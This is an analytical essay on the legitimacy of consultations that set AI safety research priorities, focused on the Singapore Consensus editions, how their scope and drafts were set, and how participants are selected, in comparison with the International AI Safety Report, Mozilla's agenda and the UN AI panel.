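# Legitimacy in consultations that set AI safety research priorities

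## What these consultations are and what legitimacy means for them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers cannot study every problem at once, so governments, institutes and AI companies have begun to draw up shared lists of what to study first. On 18 and 19 May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss one such list. Two months later, a writing team led by Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev published it as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

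The meeting had no power to make a laboratory or a research council follow its list, and organisations that took no part have plans of their own. They might follow the list because they find its arguments convincing. But the topics range from screening commercial DNA orders to testing groups of AI agents together, and hardly any reader can judge all of them at first hand. Most will rely in part on who drew up the list and how. An agenda's process legitimacy is the standing it earns in this way, apart from whether its content is right.

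### Consultations and their neighbours

A research agenda is a published list of problems that its makers think deserve study, whether or not the list ranks them. One way to make such a list is a multi-stakeholder consultation, in which a convener asks several kinds of party for their views before anyone settles the text. The convener is the body that calls the consultation, pays for it and sends the invitations. The parties are usually researchers, companies, governments and civil society groups, and sometimes the public. Presenting a finished document to the same mix of parties is not a consultation, because the text is already settled.

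A literature review reports what published research has found, and a reader can check it against the works it cites. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of 29 governments, is a review of this kind. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the report's first, interim edition as mainly a synthesis of academic research, with no mechanism for including the public's views. Casper and colleagues present their own document as an "agenda-focused complement" to the report. An agenda puts some problems before others, and a reader cannot check that judgement against a bibliography. In practice the two kinds of document overlap, since both Singapore editions started from a synthesis of existing proposals. For the 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global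 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), these included research frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of an agenda's content can therefore be older than the consultation.

In an opinion survey, people answer separately and the surveyor publishes the spread of answers, so readers can see if a third of them disagreed. Participants in a consultation work on one text, which may not show that a third of them disagreed with it. A technical standard sets requirements for a product or process that an auditor can check, whereas a consultation produces a list of open questions, which contains no requirements to meet. Applicants answer a funding call because they want the money, whatever they think of how the funder chose the topics, and the funder needs no justification beyond its right to spend its own budget.

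Casper and colleagues call their list a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". But they sort the research topics under policy headings such as cyber misuse, child safety and mental health, and they hope to inform research funding, standards and international coordination. They are therefore asking others to change what they do, which is enough to raise the question of legitimacy.

### Deserving deference and getting it

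Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* defines both for international bodies. An institution is normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule, and sociologically legitimate if people widely believe that it does. Ruling here includes issuing rules and penalizing non-compliance or rewarding compliance. The convener of a research consultation does not rule even in this loose sense, since nobody is penalized for ignoring the list, so the definitions need scaling down. An agenda has normative legitimacy if the process that produced it deserves deference, and sociological legitimacy if people do defer to it. To defer to an agenda is to give it weight in one's own decisions because of how its makers arrived at it, beyond the weight its arguments carry.

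In *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (2007), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf starts from the function of legitimacy, which is to secure people's voluntary acceptance of decisions that go against their interests or preferences. This deference is easy to mistake for agreement. Without legitimacy, a government would have to depend on expensive controls and sanctions. The European Union relies heavily on voluntary compliance because it has no police force or jails to use against its member states, and a research convener has only voluntary compliance to rely on.

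This account also gives a way to test whether a laboratory defers to an agenda. Suppose the agenda's top priority is building tests for dangerous capabilities. If a laboratory was already building such tests and continues, its behaviour is no evidence of the agenda's legitimacy. If it moves staff from a project it preferred, and neither new money nor the agenda's arguments explain the move, it has deferred. Public praise is weak evidence because professed beliefs are only loosely connected to behaviour, as Scharpf cautions about opinion polls. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes acceptance from agreement. It holds that a democratic process should leave people accepting that the process was fair and well considered, even if they don't all agree that the best decision won.

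A consultation can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. People might defer to a list that three friends wrote over a weekend because its steering committee is famous, and ignore one that an unknown convener produced through a scrupulous process. Pouget and colleagues argue that scientific rigour alone does not bring political buy-in or perceived legitimacy, and that the existing range of perspectives also needs meaningful representation. Their claim is an informed judgement, based on an expert workshop and experience with bodies such as the UN's climate panel, rather than a measured effect.

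### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf's earlier paper, *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), draws two sources of democratic legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy requires that binding decisions come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy requires that decisions serve the common interest by dealing with problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or through voluntary cooperation. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. Schmidt and Wood's *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) judges it by the accountability of the decision-makers and by the transparency, inclusiveness and openness of the process. For a research agenda,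 input legitimacy depends on who took part, throughput legitimacy on how the convener ran the procedure, and output legitimacy on how well the result works.

Input legitimacy requires a group of people who recognise each other as members and accept collective decisions. Scharpf points out that national democracies usually take such a group for granted. An AI safety agenda has no such group behind it. Casper and colleagues observe that misuse or malfunction in one place can do harm anywhere in the world. Nearly everyone is therefore an affected party, but the people who attended came from 13 countries. Scharpf found a similar gap between states. The German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for those rates.

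Output legitimacy has a different weakness, because years may pass before anyone can tell whether work on the listed problems reduced any harm. Schmidt and Wood regard throughput as indispensable where political input is remote or diffuse and where results are indeterminate in the short term. Both conditions hold for a research agenda, so its legitimacy depends in large part on the procedure used to set it.

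However, a convener cannot make an agenda legitimate through good procedure alone. Theorists often assume that input and output can offset each other, so that good results excuse thin participation and popular approval excuses poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that throughput, the quality of the procedure, does not work this way. An excellent procedure cannot make up for bad results or missing participants, but a bad one can discredit both the results and the participation, and the agenda with them.

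Some theorists doubt that the third category, throughput, is worth having. Schmidt and Wood reply to two critics, Steffek and Parker. Steffek holds that throughput adds no substantive standard to the two older categories, and he questions whether public anger at European institutions has much to do with procedure. Parker argues that a forum that must reach consensus will always exclude someone. In their reply, the two largely accept the theoretical criticism but say the critics expect too much of the concept, which Schmidt and Wood offer only as a complement.

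Parker's objection applies directly to the Singapore documents, both of which aim to collect points of broad consensus among diverse researchers. In Scharpf's view, consensus is strong on the input side of legitimacy because people who have consented cannot complain of injury. It is weaker on the output side because the search for agreement can block any effective solution. In a research agenda, a rule of consensus tends to exclude the problems on which experts disagree most, which may be the ones most in need of study. The 2026 edition does, however, include a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, about which experts are far from unanimous.

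### Selection, representation and endorsement

Transparent selection, a part of throughput legitimacy, means that the convener publishes whom it invited, by what rule, who applied the rule and who declined, in enough detail for an outsider to check. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot can meet this standard if its organiser publishes the sampling method, the quotas and the refusals, because outsiders can then compare the actual members with those the method should have produced. The 2026 Singapore meeting comes close to meeting this standard but falls short. Its organisers name the contributors, nearly all with an affiliation, and separate the steering committee from the writers and the secretariat. However, their account of the process includes no rule for invitations and no record of refusals, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing group declined an invitation or never received one.

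Inclusive representation means that the groups whose interests or knowledge the agenda affects are present and have real influence. It belongs to both input and throughput. Schmidt concedes that the boundary is fuzzy here, because a civil society group supplies input when it voices its members' concerns but becomes part of throughput once it takes part directly in decisions. Seger and colleagues describe a design that would meet the criterion, in which a representative sample of the affected population hears experts and interested parties and then decides the recommendations itself.

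In the first round of the International AI Safety Report, representatives of 30 nations, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record dissent. The Irish representative did so, objecting that the tone was too negative. But most of the world's governments were absent, and those present had no vote on the wording. Pouget and colleagues report that the participating countries were largely high-income, that the UK government alone set the procedures, and that the chair kept full editorial control.

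An endorsement is a statement by a person or organisation that they support the final text. It is binding if it obliges the endorser to do something checkable, such as fund, adopt or report on the agenda. The criterion of binding endorsement mainly concerns output legitimacy, because it ties the list to later action. It also strengthens accountability, which Schmidt and Wood describe as a process that starts with giving information, moves to discussion and may end in sanctions. A research council would meet the criterion by signing an agenda and promising to publish each year the share of its grants that went to the listed problems. Under the "Windfall Clause", a proposal of the same form from a neighbouring field that Seger and colleagues discuss, an AI company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of world economic output.

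The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar but more demanding process. Representatives of its 195 member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the wording hard to disown, but their approval doesn't oblige any government to fund or change anything. The 2025 Singapore contributors committed to much less. They spoke "in their individual capacities", so a Google DeepMind researcher's name on the list doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything.

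Schmidt and Wood warn against treating such standards as a checklist, since they can conflict. Publishing the list of participants may reveal how unbalanced it was. Demanding binding endorsement may drive away organisations that made the meeting inclusive. A consultation can also formally satisfy all three criteria and still suffer capture, meaning that its result is steered towards one party's interests, whether or not anyone intends it.

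### Merit and the choice of harms

All of this assumes that people other than scientists should have a say. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the classic argument against this assumption in his essay *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle together. Each watches which pieces the others fit and then tries whichever piece now looks possible, so they coordinate their independent choices without central direction, much as buyers and sellers do by responding to prices. If a central authority handed out the pieces, he argued, the group could do no more than that authority could alone. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlaps keep standards roughly equal across science. Polanyi thought attempts to steer research towards public benefit would fail because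 nobody can foresee which discoveries will prove useful.

Taken strictly, Polanyi's argument counts against any central agenda, including one written only by scientists. People who cite him to exclude the public from priority-setting therefore need a further argument for letting a committee of eminent researchers set the agenda.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher answered the general position in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argued that every question's significance depends on what people want to know or be able to do. He called science "well-ordered" when it pursues the questions that an ideal discussion would select. In that discussion, people with different outlooks start with their own preferences, then revise them after learning from experts what research might offer and hearing what the others need. Once they have weighed the outcomes they care about, experts estimate how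 likely each line of research is to produce those outcomes, and the group chooses within its budget and moral limits.

In the 2026 Singapore list, Casper and colleagues judge the science on child sexual abuse material and the "nudification" of images to be comparatively mature, and they think the remaining obstacles are mainly standardisation and adoption. This work would rank near the bottom by scientific interest, but they include it among their priority areas, alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The obvious reason is that the harm is so grave. Experiments can't settle how much weight to give abuse that is happening now against a small chance of an engineered pandemic.

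Polanyi and Kitcher both made concessions to the opposing view. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion can be mistaken and can suppress original work for a time, but he thought the risk worth taking. His argument also concerned academic science, whereas AI safety research exists to reduce harm, so its defenders can hardly call the choice of harms irrelevant. Kitcher rejected putting research to a popular vote, which he thought would hand control to the ignorant, and he left estimates of feasibility to experts. He also did not expect anyone to hold the ideal discussion. His standard applies to the result, so a research programme might meet it without any consultation. The standard shows why values enter the choice of research, but leaves open whether any particular consultation reflects those values.

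Kitcher seems to have the better argument about choosing between harms, though Polanyi's case remains strong for choosing methods within a problem. The division of labour is hard to carry out because it depends on experts who can supply usable probabilities. Casper and colleagues write that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". That is a wide range, and whoever picks a point within it largely determines the ranking. The selection of the scientists therefore needs as much scrutiny as the selection of everybody else.

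Letting anyone take part does not by itself solve the problem of values. Seger and colleagues note that participants in such exercises have generally selected themselves, so the results may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. People with spare time or a prior stake take part, and nobody has authorised them to speak for those who don't. Invitation-only meetings add a second filter, because the convener also chooses whom to invite. Seger and colleagues favour representative deliberation, in which organisers choose participants by stratified random selection and give them access to experts. This is about as close as a real procedure comes to Kitcher's ideal discussion. Meta has used such deliberations to settle contested value questions of its own, first in national and transnational pilots and then on a nearly global scale.

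## Who calls the meeting, sets its scope and writes the first draft

Participants, whether chosen by lot or by invitation, usually arrive after someone else has set the topic and written a draft. In both Singapore consultations, a small group decided what the meeting would cover and prepared a text before most participants could comment. Those early choices may have shaped the agenda as much as the debate did.

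### The two Singapore procedures

Singapore's government called the first meeting soon after the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, where the US and the UK refused to sign a joint declaration. Davies reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that the government chose not to wait for the next global summit, in India.

The work began with a planning committee of eight people, all from universities or research institutes. They included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee prepared a consultation draft from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other documents, and the organisers sent it to all participants. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April 2025. The text went through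 several revisions in response to written and spoken comments, and Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the result on 8 May. Their writing team of five included two officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

For 2026 the organisers updated the 2025 text. The committee, now called a steering committee, grew to 14 members. All eight planners stayed, and the six newcomers included Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers; and an IMDA official. This time the draft went to the committee and the participants for comment. More rounds of revision followed the May meeting.

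A secretariat of seven ran the 2026 process. Four of its members came from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The contributor list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* shows that these organisations also supplied three of the 14 committee members and five of the seven writing coordinators. Two people served on both the writing team and the secretariat. The secretariat, committee and writing team were therefore not independent of one another. The overlap may only reflect which organisations had staff to spare, but a participant who thought the writers had mishandled her comment would still have found their colleagues on the committee and the secretariat.

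The convener also openly stated its own reasons for holding the meeting. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, told participants that Singapore cannot outspend larger countries on AI. It hopes to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people trust the technology, and she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". The introductions to both editions similarly present safety research as a way to help people adopt AI with confidence while leaving "maximal space for innovation". A convener with no interest in the outcome would be hard to find, since somebody has to pay for the meeting. But a participant who thought that some AI systems should not be built at all would have been commenting on a text that opened with the opposite assumption.

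### What changed between the editions

The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. Societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI-related harm, got one paragraph at the end of the control section. In 2026 it became a fourth area with three sections of its own. The 2026 edition argues that this change is needed because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough.

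This promotion is partly a rearrangement of existing material, so a reader who compares only the headings will overestimate the change. In 2025 the control section already covered monitoring the wider AI ecosystem (such as tracing where AI-generated images or downloadable models come from), watching for malicious users and preparing for emergencies. The 2026 writers moved all of this under resilience and added new topics, including the screening of commercial DNA orders and public education about AI scams and propaganda. They also expanded a clause about how institutions might adapt to autonomous AI systems into a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight.

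The science of measurement had its own section in 2025 but has no heading in 2026. A section on "highly capable AI systems" replaced one on the "AGI and ASI control problem", which was about AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities. A new section covers AI models that anyone can download. The organisers also added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, one of which is to give an agent no more access than its task requires.

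Neither the text nor the account of the process shows which changes the participants proposed and which were already in the draft they received. An outsider can't tell whether the meeting gave more prominence to societal resilience or approved a change the writers had already made. The difference matters because three decisions made before any debate can settle much of an agenda: what it may cover, which documents it starts from and who writes it.

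### Setting the scope

Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, and exclude AI policy research. For example, their scope includes how to detect that an AI model behaves differently when it is being tested, but not whether a law requiring companies to report incidents would reduce harm.

A scope rule can exclude a view without anyone having to suppress it. Suppose a participant believes that research on liability law would prevent more harm than any laboratory work. Under the rule, she has nowhere to record that belief. She can still sincerely say that tests for biological weapons capabilities deserve more effort than methods for editing a model's knowledge, and the organisers can count her among those who agree, but her larger disagreement won't appear in the text.

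The 2026 edition's writers give a reason to think the excluded topics matter. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. In their conclusion, they decline to claim that scientific progress is the main bottleneck. They include some research on why companies' internal processes fail to apply known safeguards, but exclude research on which laws would give companies a reason to apply them, even though their own diagnosis suggests this research could be worth more than many items on the list.

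The rule constrained even the convener. In her opening speech, Teo named four worries for Singapore: loss of trust in what people see online, cyberattacks, the effect on jobs, and dependence on a few foreign companies and countries. Cyberattacks became a priority area in the published list, and fake images come up in several places. Jobs and dependence have no priority area, though labour and market concentration are listed as possible subjects for studies of AI's effects on society.

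The boundary between technical and policy research is also loose enough that whoever applies it can make exceptions. The 2026 section on AI agents proposes work on market rules, reputation systems and institutions that would advise on acceptable AI behaviour. Many people would call that policy research. There may be good reasons to include it, but then leaving out research on liability or incident-reporting laws needs an explanation, and the writers give none.

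A legitimate procedure can limit its scope, since a meeting about everything would produce very little, but it must make public who set the limits and why, and let participants record what they would have added. The Singapore Consensus meets part of this standard. It states its limits plainly, and Tegmark and colleagues add that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. The document does not say who chose the limits or whether anyone proposed different ones. Its title also refers to global AI safety research priorities without the word "technical", so people who know only the title may think the list is broader than it is.

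### Choosing the source documents

For the 2025 edition, Tegmark and colleagues list all 13 documents that the planners used besides the International AI Safety Report. They include plans from three AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, and guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The others are mostly academic surveys, including one from 2021 on the ethical and social risks of language models. None of the 13 comes from a consumer, labour or human rights organisation.

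A topic in the source documents goes into the first draft and stays there unless somebody objects, while a missing topic is added only if a participant proposes it and a writer accepts the proposal. Since most people comment only on what they know best, most items in a long draft will probably pass without challenge, and a large group can honestly approve a list that none of its members would have drawn up.

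Using many sources guards against this if the sources are independent, but in Singapore they were only partly independent. Bengio chairs the main source, the International AI Safety Report, and sat on the planning committee. He also co-wrote another source, a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks, with a group that included Song, a fellow planner, and Sören Mindermann, one of the draft's writers. Mindermann and Stephen Casper, who also worked on the draft, both helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Casper co-wrote a further source on technical AI governance. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, because the people best qualified to write an agenda have usually written one before. But it means the views of the same few people can enter the draft through several documents and be mistaken for independent agreement.

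The sources also shaped how the agenda divides the field. Tegmark and colleagues say the International AI Safety Report inspired their three areas, and each area opens with a reference to the matching chapter. Participants could add topics within those areas, but redrawing the areas would have meant rewriting the document, and the 12 days between the meeting and publication left little time for that.

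The organisers' main source had broader backing than their own meeting, which included people from 13 countries. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Starting from that report brings in some of the perspectives absent from the meeting. However, the panel advised on an assessment of the evidence, not on which problems researchers should take up first, so its backing supports an agenda's account of the risks more than its choice of priorities.

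The 2026 edition is less transparent about its sources than the 2025 edition, which lets readers look up all 13 documents and see what the planners took from each. The 2026 account of the process mentions the International AI Safety Report and other "recent research prioritisation frameworks" but doesn't name the others, so readers cannot tell whether it drew on the same companies' plans again or whose plans it added.

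### Holding the pen

Writers have influence even when they try to be fair, because they decide how much space a topic gets and what to do when two comments conflict. The 2025 edition has a subsection on AI systems "guaranteed" to meet their specification, for instance by mathematical proof. The main paper it cites has Bengio, Russell and Tegmark among its authors, and all three sat on the planning committee. Tegmark and colleagues also twice cite work by his MIT group on how reliably weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

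Scientists routinely cite their own work, so these passages need not reflect favouritism. The writers also acknowledge that proof-based methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the most advanced systems. But a participant who thought the whole approach unpromising would have had to say so to a committee that included three of its proponents. She might reasonably have chosen to focus on a topic closer to her own work. The subsection would then have stayed in the document without anyone pressuring her or misreporting her view.

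The writers also decided when they had reached agreement. Neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote or a threshold for "broad consensus". Suppose ten of 100 participants object to a topic and the other 90 say nothing. A writer can fairly report broad consensus, since nine in ten raised no objection. But if only 30 participants know the topic well and all ten objectors are among them, a third of the informed participants disagree. Both descriptions are accurate, and without a rule fixed in advance, the writer chooses between them.

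The organisers had a reason to prefer the more agreeable description. On their web page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they write that it "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of research. Unlike a consultation meant to find out how much people agree, one meant to demonstrate agreement partly fails if it reports a serious split, so its writers will be tempted to soften disputed passages or leave them out. The 2026 writers concede in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the topics, but they don't say what the disagreements were or how many people held each view. The first round of the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, recorded Ireland's objection to its tone.

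A record of rejected comments would show whether the writers gave in to this temptation. Neither edition includes or mentions one. The organisers' web page invites further views from researchers but mentions no log of earlier comments or copy of the consultation draft. The organisers may hold such records privately, but outsiders can't use them to check the result. A useful log would list each comment, the kind of organisation it came from, and whether the writers accepted it and why. If that were too much work, publishing the first draft alone would let readers see what the consultation had changed.

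### A different starting point in San Francisco

Five months before the first Singapore meeting, another group drew up an AI safety research agenda from different premises. On 19 November 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 experts together in San Francisco. The French government's AI Action Summit co-sponsored the event. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, twelve of the experts first spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper that framed the discussions, and designed the tracks that participants would follow. (The published list of participants marks 16 people as members of this working group, and Mozilla does not explain the difference.)

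These organisers also set the scope and did the preparatory work, but they started from the values of open-source software. Participants adopted the premise that no AI model is safe in every setting, because safety depends on who uses it, in which language and for what purpose. The resulting agenda had five tracks: gaps in existing definitions of harm, open-source safety tools, filters for harmful content, the risks of AI agents, and ways for affected communities to contribute.

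The two agendas differ even on a subject they share, AI agents. In San Francisco, participants worked through cases in which an agent chooses a babysitter or books a holiday, and they looked for privacy leaks, mishandled money and misunderstood goals. The 2025 Singapore edition also covers everyday reliability, but it gives a whole subsection to very capable systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Mozilla reports no discussion of that danger. Some participants in San Francisco also insisted that the military use of AI is a technical issue as well as a political one, because the systems' performance is so uncertain. Neither Singapore edition has a section on military use. Participants in San Francisco debated the line between technical and policy questions, which the Singapore organisers drew before their meeting began.

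The contrast is partly explained by different participants, but a few people took part in both efforts. Song attended in San Francisco and then helped plan the Singapore meeting. Three other San Francisco attendees, Nouha Dziri, Sarah Schwettmann and Yifan Mai, are listed among the 2025 Singapore contributors, and Dziri had belonged to Mozilla's working group. If each of them sincerely supported both texts, the same person can accept quite different agendas depending on what the convener presents. Four people are too few to prove this, and the sponsors, invitations and background papers also differed. The comparison shows that well-informed people can take "AI safety research priorities" to mean very different lists, but not how much of the difference came from the first draft.

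Mozilla's agenda is no better documented than Singapore's. Its published summary mentions no vote and no record of rejected proposals, and it often attributes a view to "participants" without saying how many held it. The Singapore planners did not include Mozilla's agenda among their 13 named sources, so their draft did not start from its broader idea of harm.

### The case for a narrow scope and an expert draft

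One good reason for the Singapore organisers' approach was that narrow technical questions might bring together countries that disagree about regulation. Tegmark told Davies that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He argued that companies could share safety concerns without giving away trade secrets. Tegmark and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. Singapore has kept to this approach. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, argued in September 2026 that countries with different approaches to regulation can still agree on safeguards, testing and the reporting of incidents.

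This argument has some merit. Researchers from leading Chinese and American AI companies contributed to the 2026 edition, and a draft that took sides on export controls or licensing would probably have lost some of them. But the comparison with Paris is weaker than it looks, because governments there had to decide whether to sign a declaration, while in Singapore individuals commented on a research list that no government had to sign. The lower stakes might have produced agreement even with a broader scope. Tegmark and Xue Lan, who both praised the result to Davies as a sign of unity, had sat on the committee that planned the meeting.

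Another defence of the narrow scope is that policy questions can go elsewhere. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, acknowledges that Southeast Asia has governance needs beyond the research priorities in the list. It points to a working group of ASEAN, the regional bloc. Singapore chairs the group, which has issued its own guides to AI governance. This division of labour is reasonable for questions about what the rules should be, but it works less well for research on policy, because issuing a guide to good practice is not the same as commissioning studies of which rules reduce harm. The paper names no forum that sets priorities for such studies.

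Speed is the main argument for letting experts write the first draft. A hundred people cannot write a technical document together in a day or two, and a text that took years to negotiate would be out of date by the time it was published. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* cites new AI capabilities and a rise in misuse as reasons for revising the list after only one year. A draft by a few well-informed people also gives everyone else something specific to criticise and is more likely to use terms consistently.

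This argument justifies having an expert write the draft, but not keeping the draft and the comments out of public view. Posting the existing draft takes minutes. Compiling a log of comments would take a secretariat perhaps a week or two, which would have been a significant burden in 2025 but a modest one in 2026, when about two months passed between the meeting and publication. The organisers might reply that people speak more freely when their remarks won't be published, especially if they work for competing companies or rival governments. The log could address that concern by giving each commenter's type of organisation instead of their name.

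The narrow scope is easier to defend, provided readers use the list only for the question it addresses. Teo told the 2026 meeting that funders had already offered to support the research projects the list prioritises. The list is useful to funders who have decided to pay for technical work, because it shows what researchers from rival companies and countries jointly regard as unsolved. It offers very little help in choosing between technical work and research on regulation, because participants were never asked to compare the two.

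## How participants are chosen, and what must be published about the choice

Participants can correct a one-sided draft only if some of them notice what it leaves out, and whether the group includes such people depends on how the convener chose it. The convener can invite people it knows, ask governments for nominees, advertise for applicants, sample published researchers, or draw citizens by lot. The International AI Safety Report and a new UN scientific panel provide well-documented examples of two of these methods. Both review evidence rather than set research priorities, but a convener drawing up a research agenda faces the same choices.

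### Invitation and referral

A convener that invites its own contacts decides alone who takes part. This method is quick, and it reaches busy specialists who would never answer an advertisement. It also favours people whose work the convener has already read, funded or argued with. Outsiders can see who came, but they can't check the choice unless the convener publishes its selection rule and the refusals, which the Singapore organisers did not do.

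Conveners often try to broaden the group of participants by asking the first invitees to suggest others. Much of the convener's own bias remains, although people in the field appear to be making the choice.

In a hypothetical field split evenly between school A, which studies dangers from very capable future systems, and school B, which studies harms from systems already in use, a convener picks ten people, eight of them from A. Each names five others, four from their own school and one from the other. The eight members of A name 32 people from A and eight from B, and the two members of B name eight from B and two from A. If nobody is named twice, school A has 34 of the 50 new names (68%) and 42 of the 60 places including the original ten (70%).

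| Wave | New names | School A among new names | School A among everyone so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener's picks | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| First referral | 50 | 68% | 70% |
| Second referral | 250 | 61% | 63% |
| Third referral | 1,250 | 56% | 58% |

School A's share starts 30 percentage points above an even split, and each wave cuts that lead by two-fifths, to 18 points and then to about 11. But each wave is also five times as large as the last, so a convener who wants 60 participants has to stop after one wave, with seven in ten of them from School A. Nobody would have acted unfairly, and the convener could truthfully say that colleagues had put forward 50 of the 60.

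Further waves of nominations don't guarantee balance either. If members of school A choose 90% of their names from their own school and members of school B choose 70% from theirs, school A's share of new names settles at 75%, whatever mix the convener started with. The result depends on the two schools' naming habits, not their size. Researchers whom nobody names never appear.

The easiest correction is to balance the first ten people the convener picks. In the original example, picking five from each school would produce an even split in every wave. To do this, the convener has to know where the field divides. It should publish its own picks separately from the people they named, so that critics can dispute its view of the divisions.

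### Nomination by governments

Governments chose the expert advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the rules for the first report, each nation present at the 2023 Bletchley summit nominated a representative, and the UN nominated one more. The rules set no qualifications for nominees.

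The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* has 33 seats, one each for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Two seats were vacant. Going by job titles, about 20 of the 31 members worked for governments or international organisations, and only four were academics. Canada sent its chief science adviser, Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, and the US a lawyer from its Department of Commerce. South Korea's nominee has the same job title as Nigeria's, presumably a copying error that outsiders can spot only because the list is public.

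A government may have good reason to nominate an official, because members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, and an official may do that better than a professor. But a government is unlikely to nominate its own critics. Outsiders can check who represents each country, but not how the government picked that person or whom it passed over.

The nominees also have less influence than their position suggests. The chair, who controls the wording, also decides the scope and appoints the writers and senior advisers under the 2024 rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only". The chair's choice of writers therefore affects the text more than governments' choice of who may comment on it, yet outsiders know less about the chair's choice. They can see the writers' names and affiliations.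 The rules call for "a range of backgrounds" but don't require the chair to explain individual appointments.

Accounts of where these rules came from also differ. Pouget and colleagues claim that the UK set them alone, while the UK government (2025) says that the chair and the panel agreed on them. Both could be true if the panel accepted rules that the UK had already written.

### Open application to the UN panel

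The UN used an open call to find candidates for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. The criteria are expertise in AI or related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.

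The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* for its 40-member scientific panel on AI required applicants to submit a form and a short CV in English by 31 October 2025. The posts are unpaid. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

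The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. Anyone can check the nationality limit against the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, where only the US, China and Germany have two members each. But the members' nationalities make the panel look more geographically spread than their workplaces are. At least seven members are mainly affiliated with a US university or company, including a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton and an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon. Members who work outside their home countries may understand two research cultures well.

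An open call reaches people outside the convener's circle, but it favours those who hear about it, write good English and have an employer that will allow three years of unpaid work. A large pool of applicants also gives the selectors more discretion. With 65 candidates for each seat, they could probably have assembled many different panels that met every published criterion, and the FAQ's account of how they narrowed the field mostly repeats those criteria. The US representative complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN chose the panel. She was not neutral, since her government also objected to the panel's existence, but her complaint about transparency was largely right.

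Publishing basic information about participants can help others scrutinize the choice. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Ukraine's representative questioned the appointment of a Russian expert who manages part of a state-owned bank. The expert's published biography includes that job. However, the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine registered its objection to one member by abstaining on the whole list.

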